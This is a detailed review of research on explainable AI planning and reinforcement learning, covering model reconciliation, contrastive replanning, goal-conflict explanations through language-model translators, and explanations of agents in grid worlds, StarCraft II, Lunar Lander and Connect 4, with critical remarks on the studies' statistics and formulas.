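The test used a warehouse robot that takes a fragile box to a station for inspection. The instructions described the station only as a place to go when the battery is low, and participants could see that the battery was full, so the detour had no apparent purpose. The researchers recruited 45 people online and showed each person eight runs, with seven messages in random order after the first run. They discarded seven people who weren't puzzled by anything in the first run, and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, on the labels from the other 38.

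The tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps puzzled people. If nine steps in ten seemed fine, a program that always answered "fine" would score 0.9. More interestingly, the tree predicted that participants would only need to be told that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. From that, they could work out that this box must be fragile. A minimally complete explanation would also have included that fact, because such explanations are designed as if people make no such inferences.

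Sreedharan and colleagues assume that new users resemble the people who provided the labels. For users who don't, they suggest sorting users into types, though the system would then have to work out each new user's type. They also point out that their method doesn't require the messages to be true. The system learns which messages stop people from being puzzled, and a convincing falsehood might do that as well as a fact. Methods that correct a user's model, by contrast, use only information from the planner's model.

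### Coarser words and words that cut across

An added fact helps only if the user understands it. The 2021 paper gives two equally valid reasons for a rover to return to base: it has to drop off its samples, and its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. A mission operator may prefer the first and an engineer the second. But the basic method picks the explanation that needs the fewest changes to the model, so it would give the operator the reason about the motors if that needed fewer changes. A designer can prevent this by arranging the lattice so that the search tries simpler facts first, but then has to know in advance which terms the users will understand.

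A demonstration in the 2018 paper used such an arrangement. A robot putting away groceries hands a jar of sugar to a person instead of placing it on a high shelf. A newcomer who asks why it doesn't finish the job itself is told that it can't reach the shelf. An expert who suggests a particular grip low on the jar is told that the robot's hand would hit the table. Sreedharan and colleagues had to create the word "reachable" for this because the most detailed model has only exact hand positions and collision-free paths, and deleting those can't produce a word that summarizes them.

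A user's vocabulary can be coarser than the planner's even if it includes words the planner's lacks. It is coarser as long as the planner's facts determine whether each of the user's words applies. In the grocery task, the hand positions and paths determine whether the shelf is reachable. In Montezuma's Revenge, the console's memory determines whether a skull is on the left, so Sreedharan and colleagues could train a classifier to detect it.

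Cross-cutting vocabularies, where neither is a coarser version of the other, are a harder case. Suppose the user in the first example sorts corridors into quiet and busy ones, while the robot's model has only their lengths and whether their doors are locked. The user may see a difference between two corridors that are identical in the robot's model, and two quiet corridors may differ in that model because one is locked. The user's model therefore isn't in the lattice. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2021 paper, where even the version for false beliefs requires that the user's model contain no facts the robot's model lacks.

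When the user's vocabulary is coarser than the planner's, the search can always answer a foil that fails in the full model, because in the worst case it can add every fact. This still works here if the user names a specific route, because "the door is locked" rules out the main corridor whether or not it is quiet. But if the user asks why the robot didn't take a quiet route, the system can't tell which routes are quiet. Learning from people's labels wouldn't solve this either, because the 2019 method predicts their reactions from the robot's own description of each state. If people find a step puzzling only when the corridor is busy, their labels will look inconsistent. A classifier could supply the missing word only if the robot's data, such as its camera images, showed how many people were in each corridor.

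## Putting "why not?" to a planner

One way to explain why the robot avoided the main corridor is to correct the user's model. Another is to have the planner make a new plan that uses the corridor, so the user can see the result. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues developed this second approach in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. It doesn't need a copy of the user's model, and a user who prefers the new plan can keep it.

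### Replanning under the user's condition

Their example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves in a ring. Only one robot fits at a shelf at a time. Before a robot can unload a pallet, one of them has to set up the shelf, which it can't do while carrying a pallet. In the planner's plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and then moves on to shelf 2. Jerry carries one pallet to shelf 6, picks up another there and takes it to shelf 1. The plan's cost is the time it takes, 20.003 minutes.

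A user asks why Tom moves to shelf 2 when he has nothing left to do. The system adds a fact to the model, "Tom has not moved from shelf 1 to shelf 2". The fact is true at the start, the move makes it false, and the goal now requires it to be true at the end, so no valid plan can include the move. The planner then solves the altered problem like any other. In the new plan, which has a cost of 23.502, Tom goes back for the second pallet himself while Jerry waits, because Jerry couldn't get in if Tom stayed at shelf 1.

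If Π is the original problem and φ is the user's condition, every plan for the restricted problem Π × φ is also a plan for Π. It follows that

lowest cost for Π × φ ≥ lowest cost for Π

and the difference is the price of the user's suggestion, here about 3.5 minutes.

The difference has this meaning only if the planner finds the best plan both times, and on larger problems it may not. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about standard planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the restricted versions led to better plans than the original. In the most extreme case, plan length fell from about 256 to 171, presumably because the added condition happened to help the search. So a user who asks "why not?" may uncover a better plan by luck. If the new plan is worse, the cause may be a poor search rather than the user's suggestion.

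### The questions people asked

To decide which questions to support, the researchers showed 15 people animations of three plans. In one a family crossed a river, in another trucks and planes delivered parcels, and in the third a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions:

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than not? | 75 |
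| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does this action come before that one, rather than after? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period? | 6 |
| Why does this action happen now, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen within a certain period? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

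The system can turn questions of the first seven types, which make up 90% of the total, into conditions. But in the largest group, the researchers supplied the foil themselves by adding "rather than not", the catch-all foil that Miller warns about. Replanning can answer these questions because the planner chooses what happens instead, though its choice may not be what the asker had in mind.

People's questions also depend on how well they know the system. When one company automated drilling with a planner, the planner's users first asked mostly about the model as a whole. Once they understood and trusted the model, they began asking about particular actions.

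For the second type in the table, the system keeps the plan up to the disputed action, substitutes the user's action and replans from there. For example, a user might ask why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than loading the pallet that is already there. If Tom loaded the pallet, both robots would be carrying pallets and no shelf would be set up. Neither robot could unload, so they could not achieve the goal.

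The planner satisfies each condition literally. When a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has him set it up and then carry on as before, at a cost of 23.004, and nobody uses the shelf. Krarup and colleagues also tried a stricter condition, which requires the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, which raised the cost to 29.003. A person who suggested shelf 4 presumably had some use for it in mind, but neither condition specifies that use.

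Every question must also use the planner's own names for actions, objects and facts. A user can't directly ask "Why did the first pallet take so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6?" because the model has no term for the time between two actions. The user can approximate it with a series of questions that push the two actions closer together. Krarup and colleagues point out that a user can reach any valid plan through some series of questions. This helps a user who has a plan in mind, but no series of questions can produce a quiet route if the model has no fact for "quiet".

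### A plan in place of a reason

In a second study, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied with their understanding of it. Everyone saw the new plan next to the original. For half, the system also coloured the differences and highlighted the costs. This group averaged 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Its typical answer to the satisfaction questions was "somewhat agree", while the other group's was neutral.

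The published p-value for the difference in satisfaction is about 0.0000001. That value and the reported test statistic imply well over a hundred observations, so the researchers seem to have counted each questionnaire answer as if it came from a different person. The difference may still be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests. The study also can't show whether replanning helped, because both groups had it.

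Several participants wanted more than a comparison. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The system shows that Tom fetches the second pallet and that the plan takes 3.5 minutes longer, but the user has to work out from a list of timed actions that Tom would otherwise be in Jerry's way. Three of the paper's example questions are about different actions but lead to the same alternative plan. Krarup and colleagues suggest that a future version could give the reason in a sentence, by stating which action the planner had to substitute, and for what.

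### When the planner finds no plan

For 86 of the 840 random questions, the planner found no plan in the time allowed, which was three minutes for most problems. Thirty of these failures were among the 120 questions that asked to leave an action out, the type people had asked most often. "The plan can't work without it" would be an excellent answer to "why is that action there?", but running out of time doesn't prove that it's true.

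*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that combine separate choices with continuously changing quantities, such as the speed of a car or the level of water in a tank. No procedure can decide for every such problem whether a plan exists, so a planner's failure to find one is especially hard to interpret. Sarwar adds a check that tries to prove that no plan exists within set limits. If it succeeds, the user knows that the problem can't be solved within those limits, though a plan might still exist beyond them.

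Sarwar covers eight classes of question, including some that Krarup and colleagues' list lacks. A user can ask for an action to occur less often, or ask whether a plan with fewer steps would work. A web tool that Sarwar and colleagues presented in 2024 answers seven such questions. It replans repeatedly to find the best alternative the planner can provide, which makes the comparison with the original plan fairer. Users can also switch between two planners and compare the explanations, but they still have to phrase their questions in the planners' terms.

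### From a question to a revised plan

Krarup and colleagues' system treats the question as a request for understanding, though a user who prefers the alternative plan can adopt it. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) also treats the question as a sign of what the user wants. It helps a fire chief plan the response to a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief proposes to send small engines, send big engines, post on social media and then speak to the media. In the system's model, sending small engines rules out sending big ones, and posting on social media rules out speaking to the media, who will pick up the news from the post. The chief doesn't know about either constraint.

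The system can explain the problem by model reconciliation, using the smallest set of corrections to the chief's model that rules out every plan with these four actions in this order. This can be shorter than a minimally complete explanation because it only has to refute the chief's proposal. It may be too short here, however, because either correction alone rules out the whole list. If the system explains only the problem with the big engines, the chief could drop them and then run into the problem with the media.

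The system can also revise the plan, in one of three ways:

- It can offer the nearest plan, which keeps as much of the chief's proposal as possible.
- It can show the chief which actions conflict and ask which to give up.
- It can list the largest workable parts of the proposal and let the chief choose one.

The nearest plan requires the least effort from the chief, but the system then decides which actions to sacrifice. With the list, the chief makes that decision, but the list may be long. In this example it has four entries, one for each combination of the two kinds of engine and the two ways of informing the public. With ten such pairs of options, it would have 1,024.

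According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, if the proposal works as it stands, the system suggests a full plan that includes it. Valmeekam and colleagues decided against refuting proposals that work but cost more, because the chief is in charge and may have preferences the system lacks. The chief can therefore challenge a plan by asking "why not send both?" and, if both are possible, get a plan that sends both.

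The challenge succeeds only on matters of preference. If the chief knows the system is wrong about the engines, the chief still has no way to correct the model. The system also assumes that people want what they ask about. A chief who asks why the plan leaves out the big engines may only be checking that there is a good reason.

The chief makes a proposal by choosing actions from a menu. The actions have names like "DEPLOY_BIG_ENGINES_FIRECHIEF_MESAFIRE_BYENG". The chief can also speak, but has to use the complete action names. The system then displays a transcript and asks for confirmation before it changes anything. A fire chief who uses the system every week might learn these names, but an occasional user is unlikely to.

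### Which goals conflict

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues built a system for people without this kind of expertise. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, they put language models between the user and a planner. Users ask about goals, such as cooking dinner, and the system answers by calculating which goals can't be achieved together.

The calculation uses two kinds of set. Let G be all the goals the user would like to achieve.

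- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals from G that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal from G makes the rest of G achievable, with none removed unnecessarily.

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so the only minimal unsolvable subset is {dinner, match}. The minimal correction sets are {dinner} and {match}, because dropping either goal resolves the conflict. (The paper prints the unsolvable subset as two separate sets with one goal each, which must be a slip, since each goal is achievable alone.)

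The two kinds of set differ more when conflicts overlap. An example in the instructions for the language models has five:

- Alice's basketball, Alice's time with friends, and laundry
- Alice's time with friends, and cooking lunch
- Laundry, and cooking lunch
- Alice's basketball, and cooking lunch
- Alice's homework, and Alice's time with friends

A correction set has to include at least one goal from every conflict. Giving up lunch resolves the three conflicts that involve it, and giving up time with friends resolves the other two, so these two goals form a correction set. The other three correction sets each require giving up three goals. A parent with only the list of conflicts would have to work out the two-goal solution.

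Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system looks for correction sets that keep dinner and finds only {match}, so it answers that the parent would have to cancel the match. This is useful, but it doesn't explain why dinner and the match conflict, because the formal answers are sets of goals and don't include the fact that both are in the evening.

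The system supports six types of question, which the researchers collected by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. If the chosen goals can't all be achieved, the user can ask why, or how to fix the problem. If they can all be achieved, the user can ask why the plan leaves out a particular goal, whether that goal could be added, how to achieve it, and what would happen if the plan had to include it.

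### Translating the question and the answer

Three translators, all based on the language model GPT-4.1-mini, connect these questions to everyday language. The goal translator turns a sentence into a formula in a logic for statements about time. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes

□ ¬at(kid, store)

which means that at every moment, the kid is not at the store. The question translator identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns, so "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes a question about whether shopping can be achieved. The explanation translator turns the resulting sets of goals into a reply.

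When a sentence doesn't match any goal the planner can represent, the goal translator should return an empty result, written ε, so that the system can tell the user it doesn't support the request. The question translator should do the same if no question type fits. The search in Montezuma's Revenge can also end without a match, but there the system rules out candidate words by testing them in the game. Here a language model has to judge that nothing fits, and it may choose a loosely related goal instead.

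The explanation translator can also go wrong, because the meaning of an empty collection depends on the question. If the user asks why a goal is missing, an empty collection of conflicts means that the plan could include the goal without giving anything up. If the collection contains the empty set, the goal is impossible whatever else the user gives up. For a question about how to achieve a goal, these meanings are reversed, so confusing them would tell the user that an easily achieved goal is impossible.

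In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to come up with questions at all. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions. By contrast, Krarup and colleagues' 15 participants wrote about 11 questions each, although they were told to keep rewatching the animations until they couldn't think of any more. Fouilhé and colleagues responded to the pilot by adding a question suggester, another language model that proposes one to three questions as buttons above the text box.

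### Chat against menu

The main study compared the chat system with a menu that offered the same types of question and gave answers from fixed templates. The researchers recruited 131 people online to plan a family's afternoon. After a short video and a practice task, participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 activities with 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. Each activity was worth one to three points, and the best possible combination scored 27. Participants earned a bonus of up to £5 depending on their best score. Neither the planner nor the language models had access to the points, so they couldn't give participants the solution.

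| | Chat | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum score | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The groups did about equally well. Individual scores varied so much (the standard deviation was over 4 points in both groups) that the true difference could be anywhere from about one point in favour of the menu to nearly two in favour of the chat. However, the chat group found the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier.

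They also asked half as many questions, but a single question in the chat could cover many goals. Participants often chose the suggestion "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?", which the system treated as a separate question about each remaining goal. On average, their 11.4 questions produced the equivalent of 41.7 queries to the explanation system. A menu could include the same question as a button, so the study can't separate the benefit of everyday language from the benefit of suggestions and of asking about many goals at once.

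Suggestions accounted for 61.7% of the chat group's questions, and people typed the rest. Fouilhé and colleagues calculate this from a total of 1,679 questions, but by their other figures, 66 people asked 11.4 questions each, or only about 750 in all. Unless the two totals count different things, one must be wrong.

In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The menu group showed no such relationship. The researchers take this as a sign that the chat helps those who engage with it. Another possible explanation is that people who were better at the task asked better questions when they were free to.

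The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explanations of goal conflicts help. The researchers also excluded anyone who never used the explanations, so the results apply to people willing to ask at least one question. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved but not the plans themselves. The study therefore tested whether people could find a good combination of goals, and it gives little evidence about whether they understood why the planner chose particular actions.

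### A correct answer to a different question

The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the errors were in deciding what to do with a question. Sometimes the system asked for clarification it didn't need, and sometimes it treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it to the explanation translator without a new calculation. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, these errors typically led the user to ask again.

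An error rate of 9% means that about two in three people who ask 11 questions will get at least one error, if errors are equally likely each time. The rate may be higher for questions people typed themselves. The suggested questions were presumably easier to translate, because a language model that had the list of goals wrote them. If the sample had the usual share of suggested questions and all nine errors were in typed ones, the translator would have mistranslated nearly one in four typed questions. GPT-4.1-mini was a small model from April 2025, so a newer language model might do better.

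These figures don't cover the other two translators. The researchers switched off the goal translator to have everyone solve the same task, so they never tested whether it returns an empty result when it should. They also didn't measure whether the explanation translator summarised the conflicts correctly.

Everyday language lets people ask about the planner's goals without knowing what they are called, but it doesn't add to what the planner can represent. Suppose the plan includes cooking dinner, which has a fixed time in the model, as every activity in the study did. If the parent asks, "Could we make the match if we ate later?", no formal question has this meaning, so the right result is an empty one. But a language model might well choose a similar question, "Can the match be achieved?" The planner would correctly answer that the match conflicts with dinner, and the parent would conclude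 that eating later doesn't help.

Choosing the wrong type of question can have a similar effect. If the plan includes the match, the system answers "no" to "Can I cook dinner?", because it takes "can" to mean "without giving up anything the plan already achieves". If the parent asks "How can I cook dinner?", the system answers that they would have to cancel the match. Both answers are correct, but a parent who would gladly skip the match needs the second. The explanation translator receives the correction sets as well as the conflicts, so it can mention cancelling the match even when the parent only asked "can I?", but it is not guaranteed to do so.

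As a safeguard similar to RADAR-X's confirmation step, the system shows the user its interpretation of the question before giving a calculated answer. This should help the user catch a confusion between the match and the shopping. It is less likely to help the parent who wants to eat later, because "Can the match be achieved?" sounds like a fair summary of their question, and they would have to notice that it leaves out eating later. A menu would have made the gap obvious, because the parent would have looked for a question about moving dinner and not found one.

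## Learning agents explained in terms their designers chose

A planner's model contains named facts and actions, so an explanation can use those names, even if they aren't the user's own terms. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have only numbers. Many such agents estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following their policy, and choose the action with the highest estimate. If a user asks why the agent went up rather than right, "7.2 for up and 6.9 for right" could be a complete and truthful answer, but the user would learn nothing about what lies in either direction.

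Developers can supply the words a learning agent lacks by labeling the possible outcomes, drawing a diagram of causes, choosing quantities for the agent to predict, or writing the sentences themselves. The explanations are usually readable, but the words reflect what a developer thought was important.

### Comparing the outcomes of two policies

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) explains an agent in a small grid world by comparing what happens under its policy with what would happen under the user's. The agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. It observes its coordinates and what is on the neighbouring squares. Falling into a trap and getting too close to the monster bring the same large penalty, so you can't tell from the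 reward alone which one the agent is avoiding.

The words in the explanations come from two sources. A set of classifiers translates each state into concepts such as "next to a wall". Another learned function predicts an action's outcomes, such as "in a trap" or "at the goal", and the developer marks each outcome as good or bad.

Suppose the user asks why the agent goes up and then right, rather than right until it reaches a wall and then up. This foil isn't a fixed list of moves, because how long the agent keeps going right depends on where the wall is. The system turns it into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's own estimates:

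Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_I gives a bonus to the actions in the user's question. The bonus is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where *d* is the distance from the state where the user asked, so it has 37% of its full strength at a distance of σ and almost none at 3σ. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its usual behaviour.

The system simulates both policies with a learned model of the grid, translates the routes into concepts and outcomes, and reports the differences. In an invented example, the agent's route has the outcome "at the goal", and the user's route has the outcomes "in the forest" and "next to the monster". The simplest comparison lists only the consequences unique to the agent's policy, so it would include reaching the goal but omit the monster, which is the reason the user needs. Van der Waa and colleagues also define a two-way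 comparison that would include the monster.

For the user's action to be chosen over the agent's, its bonus must exceed the difference in long-term value between the two actions. The printed formula instead uses the difference in immediate reward, and subtracts in the wrong order. Two ordinary steps have the same immediate reward, so the bonus would be zero and the "user's policy" would be identical to the agent's. The idea still works if the bonus is large enough, but the formula as printed would not produce the intended foil.

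The simulation can also hide risks, because the basic version follows only the most likely result of each action. If each of five steps beside a trap has a 10% chance of ending in it, the agent has a 41% chance of falling in, but the most likely route avoids the trap. The researchers mention that the simulation could track all possible routes instead.

They showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for this grid and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information over those about a single action. The survey didn't test whether the explanations improved people's understanding. The researchers note that the best single move in such a simple grid was mostly obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

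A preference for more information is a problem for contrastive explanations, which are supposed to help by leaving things out. In the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people also often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and the complete ones were never worse, at least when they were of reasonable length. Contrastive explanations may have an advantage only when the complete explanation is too long to read, which is rare in a small grid.

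Any user would choose the words "trap" and "monster", but the labels "good" and "bad" are more personal. The developer marks the forest as bad because the reward function penalises it, so a user who doesn't mind forests would get an argument based on someone else's preferences.

### A causal graph for StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain how an agent's actions lead to their outcomes, which a list of outcomes doesn't show. Their agent plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army. They reduced the game to four actions and nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers.

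The researchers drew a graph with arrows showing which variables affect which others, and labelled each arrow with an action. For example, the arrows from supply depots and barracks to soldiers are labelled "train soldiers". The system then learned the strength of each effect by regression on the agent's recorded experience.

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the system follows the arrows from that action to the goals:

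supply depots → soldiers → enemy units and buildings destroyed

For a longer chain, it mentions only the beginning and the end, on the grounds that people mostly want to know an action's immediate purpose and final goal.

To answer "why not build barracks?", it compares this chain with the one that runs from barracks to soldiers to the same two goals. In the researchers' example, it answers that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

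This answer fails Lipton's test because barracks also lead to more destroyed enemies, so the stated goal is an equally good reason for building them. The calculation behind the answer contains a more useful contrast, between the one supply depot the agent has and the three it would have in a situation where building barracks was the right choice. "There is only one supply depot, and barracks would make sense with three" would be a real contrast, but the sentence template leaves out the numbers. It's also unclear where the three comes from, because the definition changes only the variables that building barracks affects, and supply depots are not among them.

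Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, 30 in each of four groups. One group saw no explanations. Another read which variable an action was likely to increase. The other two saw causal explanations, one group in the basic form and the other with the actions broken down in more detail. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing and chose "why" and "why not" questions from a menu. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight more clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 out of 16.

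| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Average correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Relevant variable | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.5 | 4.2 |

The basic causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). These p-values follow the paper's table, which is correct; its text swaps them. More detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than either baseline. An improvement of about one more correct prediction in eight is modest but useful.

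Trust did not improve significantly on any of the four scales, although the abstract gives the impression that it did. Participants rated the causal explanations higher than those about a relevant variable for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not significantly higher for helping them understand. The researchers suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent is untrustworthy, the result is good, because a clear explanation of a bad player should not make people trust that player.

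Participants also saw the relevant part of the graph next to each answer, so the study can't show how much they learned from the sentence. The sentence about barracks contains so little information that they may have relied heavily on the graph.

The names in the graph come from StarCraft II, so they are natural for its players and quick to teach to others, but the arrows express the researchers' theory of how the game works. If a player values barracks for a reason the theory omits, the graph has no arrow for it and the system can't add one. Madumal and colleagues say that data can test the assumed arrows, but they list having to supply the graph in advance as a weakness of their approach.

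### Splitting a preference into predictions

The graph describes the game, but the agent never uses it. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) instead build an agent that has to choose its actions using quantities people can understand.

The designers first pick features of the game, such as fuel use, a safe landing or damage to a base. For every available action, a neural network predicts the future total of each feature if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy. A second network, C, combines the predictions into a single value:

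Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

The agent chooses the action with the highest value. Its predictions are about its own future behaviour, which in turn depends on those predictions, so the two must converge together during training. Lin and colleagues prove that they do in a simplified version that stores its values in tables, provided the features are informative enough.

In the simplest case, reward decomposition, the features are named parts of the reward and C adds them up. The bars in the study by Anderson and colleagues showed such parts.

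C may also be a network in which the effect of one feature depends on the others. To compare actions *a* and *b*, the method then gives each feature a weight θᵢ, which is the average slope of C with respect to that feature along a straight line from the predictions for *b* to those for *a*. This technique has the name integrated gradients, and it guarantees that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = θ₁Δ₁ + … + θₙΔₙ

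where Δᵢ is the difference in feature *i* between the two actions. As a check with one feature, suppose that C squares its input and that the feature is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*. The slope of the square rises steadily from 2 to 6, so its average is 4. The difference in the feature is 2, and 4 × 2 = 8, which equals 9 − 1.

One of the researchers' examples comes from Lunar Lander, the game about landing a spacecraft. The lander is falling fast and spinning clockwise, and the agent prefers the main engine to the left engine. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

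| Predicted future total | Main engine | Left engine | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landing | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 100 | +30 |
| Reduction in speed | 1.5 | 1.3 | +0.2 | 40 | +8 |
| Distance from the pad | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −50 | −5 |
| Use of the main engine | 40 | 30 | +10 | −0.3 | −3 |

The contributions add up to 30, the agent's full preference for the main engine. Two features count against that engine, by a total of 8. The safe landing alone outweighs them, so the system can give it as the only reason. Lin and colleagues use the term "minimal sufficient explanation" for the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. In their actual example, the safe landing was also enough, which matches common sense because firing the left engine would make the spin worse.

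Some of their other examples exposed mistakes by the agent. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and fails if the cart leaves the track. When the cart was near the right edge, the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the edge. The researchers then reversed the situation, putting the cart near the left edge, and the agent pushed it left again. The explanation was that the agent gave too much weight to keeping the pole upright and too little to the edge. It had probably seen few such situations in training.

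The agent made a more serious mistake in Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers built on StarCraft II. A large enemy force was attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent had plenty of money for a defence, but it bought only one building there and lost. Its predictions showed that it expected a larger purchase to protect the lane but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. The method for Montezuma's Revenge couldn't have explained this choice, because it explains which action is actually better in the game, and the agent had misjudged that.

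Lin and colleagues call their explanations sound because the contributions add up exactly to the preference, but different splits can give the same total. If two features each differ by 1 and the total preference is 10, the contributions could be 5 and 5 or 12 and −2. Integrated gradients produces one split by following a straight line between the two sets of predictions, and some points on that line may be combinations that never occur in the game. The split is partly a convention unless C is a plain weighted sum, in which case the agent's own weights determine it.

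The predictions can also be wrong. One Tug of War agent predicted a negative number of surviving units. The explanation ends with the predictions, so a user who asks why the left engine makes a safe landing less likely gets no answer.

The designers chose features from the variables that describe each game and from the parts of its reward. One Tug of War agent has 17 features, such as the damage each type of unit will do to each base. Another has 131, which is too many for most people to read. The researchers hadn't tested either kind of explanation on users, so the evidence that the features are understandable comes from their own reading of examples, and they already knew the game well because they had designed it.

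### Sentences that also train the agent

Das and colleagues use whole sentences instead of quantities. Their system, State2Explanation, matches each move with one of nine sentences in Connect 4 and one of thirteen in Lunar Lander.

Two networks make the match. One turns a move, given as the situations before and after it, into a list of numbers. The other does the same for a sentence. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

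(distance between the two lists − y)²

where *y* is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Fitting pairs end up close together, which researchers call a joint embedding. To explain a new move, the system retrieves the closest sentence.

The same match can speed up the agent's training. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a game has to work out for itself which moves helped. Das and colleagues give it smaller rewards along the way whenever the system retrieves a sentence with a useful concept. In Connect 4, taking the centre or making three in a row earns 1, blocking a win earns 5 and winning earns 10. The agent then needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to win as often as one without these extra rewards. (The caption of the graph says about 200 steps, but training ran for around 400,000, so the figure in the text is more plausible.)

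In Lunar Lander, the system did about as well as the game's existing reward function, which is not very surprising because the concepts came from that function. In Connect 4, an expert-written reward that used the concepts directly also did about as well as the sentences. The gain in that game seems to come from rewarding useful moves early, and the sentences were one way to decide when to give those rewards.

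Das and colleagues wrote rules that detect each concept, used the rules to label hundreds of thousands of moves, and trained the networks on the labels. The rules could have triggered the rewards without any networks. Training networks might be worthwhile in a task where people can recognise a good move but nobody can write a rule for it. The researchers suggest collecting labels from crowd workers or from experts who think aloud, but they haven't tested this.

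The explanations also helped people, though in Lunar Lander they helped only after the system had shortened and grouped them. But people in every group, including those who saw no explanation, tended to believe they had improved.

That makes self-reported benefit a poor measure of an explanation. A useful control is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess study in which some people get placebic explanations, some get explanations that teach a concept like the fork, and others get none. This design can separate the effect of a good reason from the effect of getting any reason.

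The sentences aren't contrastive either. "It creates a three-in-a-row" may be true of both the agent's move and a move in another column. A user who asks about the other column then learns nothing about why the agent preferred its move.

For 49% of the Connect 4 moves the researchers labelled, the only suitable sentence described a generic move "not tied to a particular strategy". A strong player made these moves, and some may have prepared a threat several turns ahead. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts don't cover moves of this kind. The searches in Montezuma's Revenge can report that a word is missing, but here the human player is told that there was no particular reason for the move.

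### Built in or fitted afterwards

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable by design, from post-hoc ones, produced after the agent has finished learning. It counts 54 papers that train a readable policy directly, for instance as a set of rules, and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy.

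The agent of Lin and colleagues falls between these types. People can't read either of its networks, but they can read the predictions that pass from one to the other. The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Who chose the terms | Connection with the agent's choice | Effect on the agent's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Developers labelled states and outcomes | The system simulates the agent's policy | None |
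| Madumal and colleagues | Researchers drew the graph, with names from the game | The graph can predict many of the agent's actions | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Designers chose the features | The agent computes its choice from the features | No loss found in three games |
| Das and colleagues | Researchers chose the concepts and wrote the sentences | The sentence describes the move, and may have influenced training | Faster learning in Connect 4 |

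Lin and colleagues criticise the explanations of van der Waa and colleagues as unsound because they have no connection with how the agent computes its preferences. They do lack that connection, but the simulation runs the agent's real policy, so if the model of the grid is accurate, the explanation correctly describes what the agent will do and what will follow. It may still be wrong about why the agent acts that way. For example, an agent that learned to avoid the forest might also avoid the monster by luck, and the comparison would still present the monster as a reason.

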